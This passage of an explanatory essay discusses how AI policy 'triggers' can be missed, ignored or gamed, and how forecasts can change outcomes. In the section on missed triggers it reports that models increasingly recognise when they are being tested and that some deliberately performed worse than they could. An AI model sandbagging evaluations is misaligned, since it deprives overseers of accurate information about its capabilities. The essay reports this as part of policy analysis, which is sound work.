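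Sarma and colleagues also recommend different triggers for different policies. Security measures should respond to what a system can do in tests, because an AI that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Help for workers can respond to changes in wages and employment. But a government may need years to create retraining programmes and fund better unemployment insurance, so it has to prepare them before many people lose their jobs. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts, since research takes years to produce results and stopping and restarting it is expensive.

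### Triggers that people miss, dismiss or game

A trigger may give no warning if progress comes in jumps. OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from about 2% to about a quarter in one step, so a trigger at 10% would have gone off only after models had far exceeded it. Companies also have internal systems that are more capable than those outsiders can test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and in experiments some have performed worse than they could have.

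One response is to act when tests can't rule out a danger, without waiting for them to confirm it. Several AI companies did this in 2025 by releasing models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This rule causes more false alarms, so it suits measures that are easy to remove.

People can also see a trigger and decide to ignore it. AI has passed professional exams and saturated tests meant to last for years, but Sarma and colleagues point out that no single milestone of this kind changed policy dramatically. They therefore warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that start an automatic response, because people will disagree about what a result means and nobody can fully foresee the circumstances that determine the right response. That is a good reason not to automate drastic measures, but if a trigger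 only starts a discussion, opponents of acting can prolong it until the lead time has run out. A compromise is to make the modest first stage automatic and set a deadline for deciding on the drastic one.

Mengesha explains that companies may resist publishing a specific trigger because it limits what managers can do later, while a vague one leaves room to negotiate with regulators and respond to competitors. False alarms strengthen the case for loosening the rules. Anthropic has proposed that it could lower its required safeguards if another company passed the same danger threshold without them. This would keep a careful company from falling behind, but one careless competitor could then lead the others to weaken their precautions.

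Uncertainty about the danger level also makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to prevent a simulated climate catastrophe. Contributions collapsed when players didn't know how much was enough, even though they wanted to cooperate. He proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file dated plans stating what they would do in given situations. They could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. Nobody has tested the registry, and someone would still have to decide whether a situation described in a plan had occurred.

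Companies can also game the measure. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 TechCrunch report that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public ranking. Meta wanted a high score, but a company facing a danger trigger would want a low one and could get it by testing its model less thoroughly. Outside testers with access to unreleased models would make this harder.

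### When a forecast changes the outcome

A forecast can help bring about what it predicts. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. The industry came to use this pattern as a schedule, and Moore wrote in 1996 that it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to it. (Sarma and colleagues take the quotation from a 2004 dissertation by Robert Schaller.) A forecast of rapid AI progress could likewise speed up that progress by attracting money and researchers.

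A warning can prompt action that makes it wrong. Suppose an epidemic has a 60% chance of overwhelming hospitals if the government does nothing and a 20% chance if it closes schools, which it will do if the published forecast is 50% or higher. No single published forecast can then be right, because any forecast of 50% or higher leads to closures and a true risk of 20%, while any lower forecast leads to inaction and a true risk of 60%.

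The forecaster can avoid this by publishing both forecasts, 60% without closures and 20% with them. The pair also shows officials how much closing the schools would help. But if the schools close and the hospitals cope, critics may call the warning a false alarm. Officials should therefore record the no-closure forecast before they act, and judge it by how similar places fared without closures.
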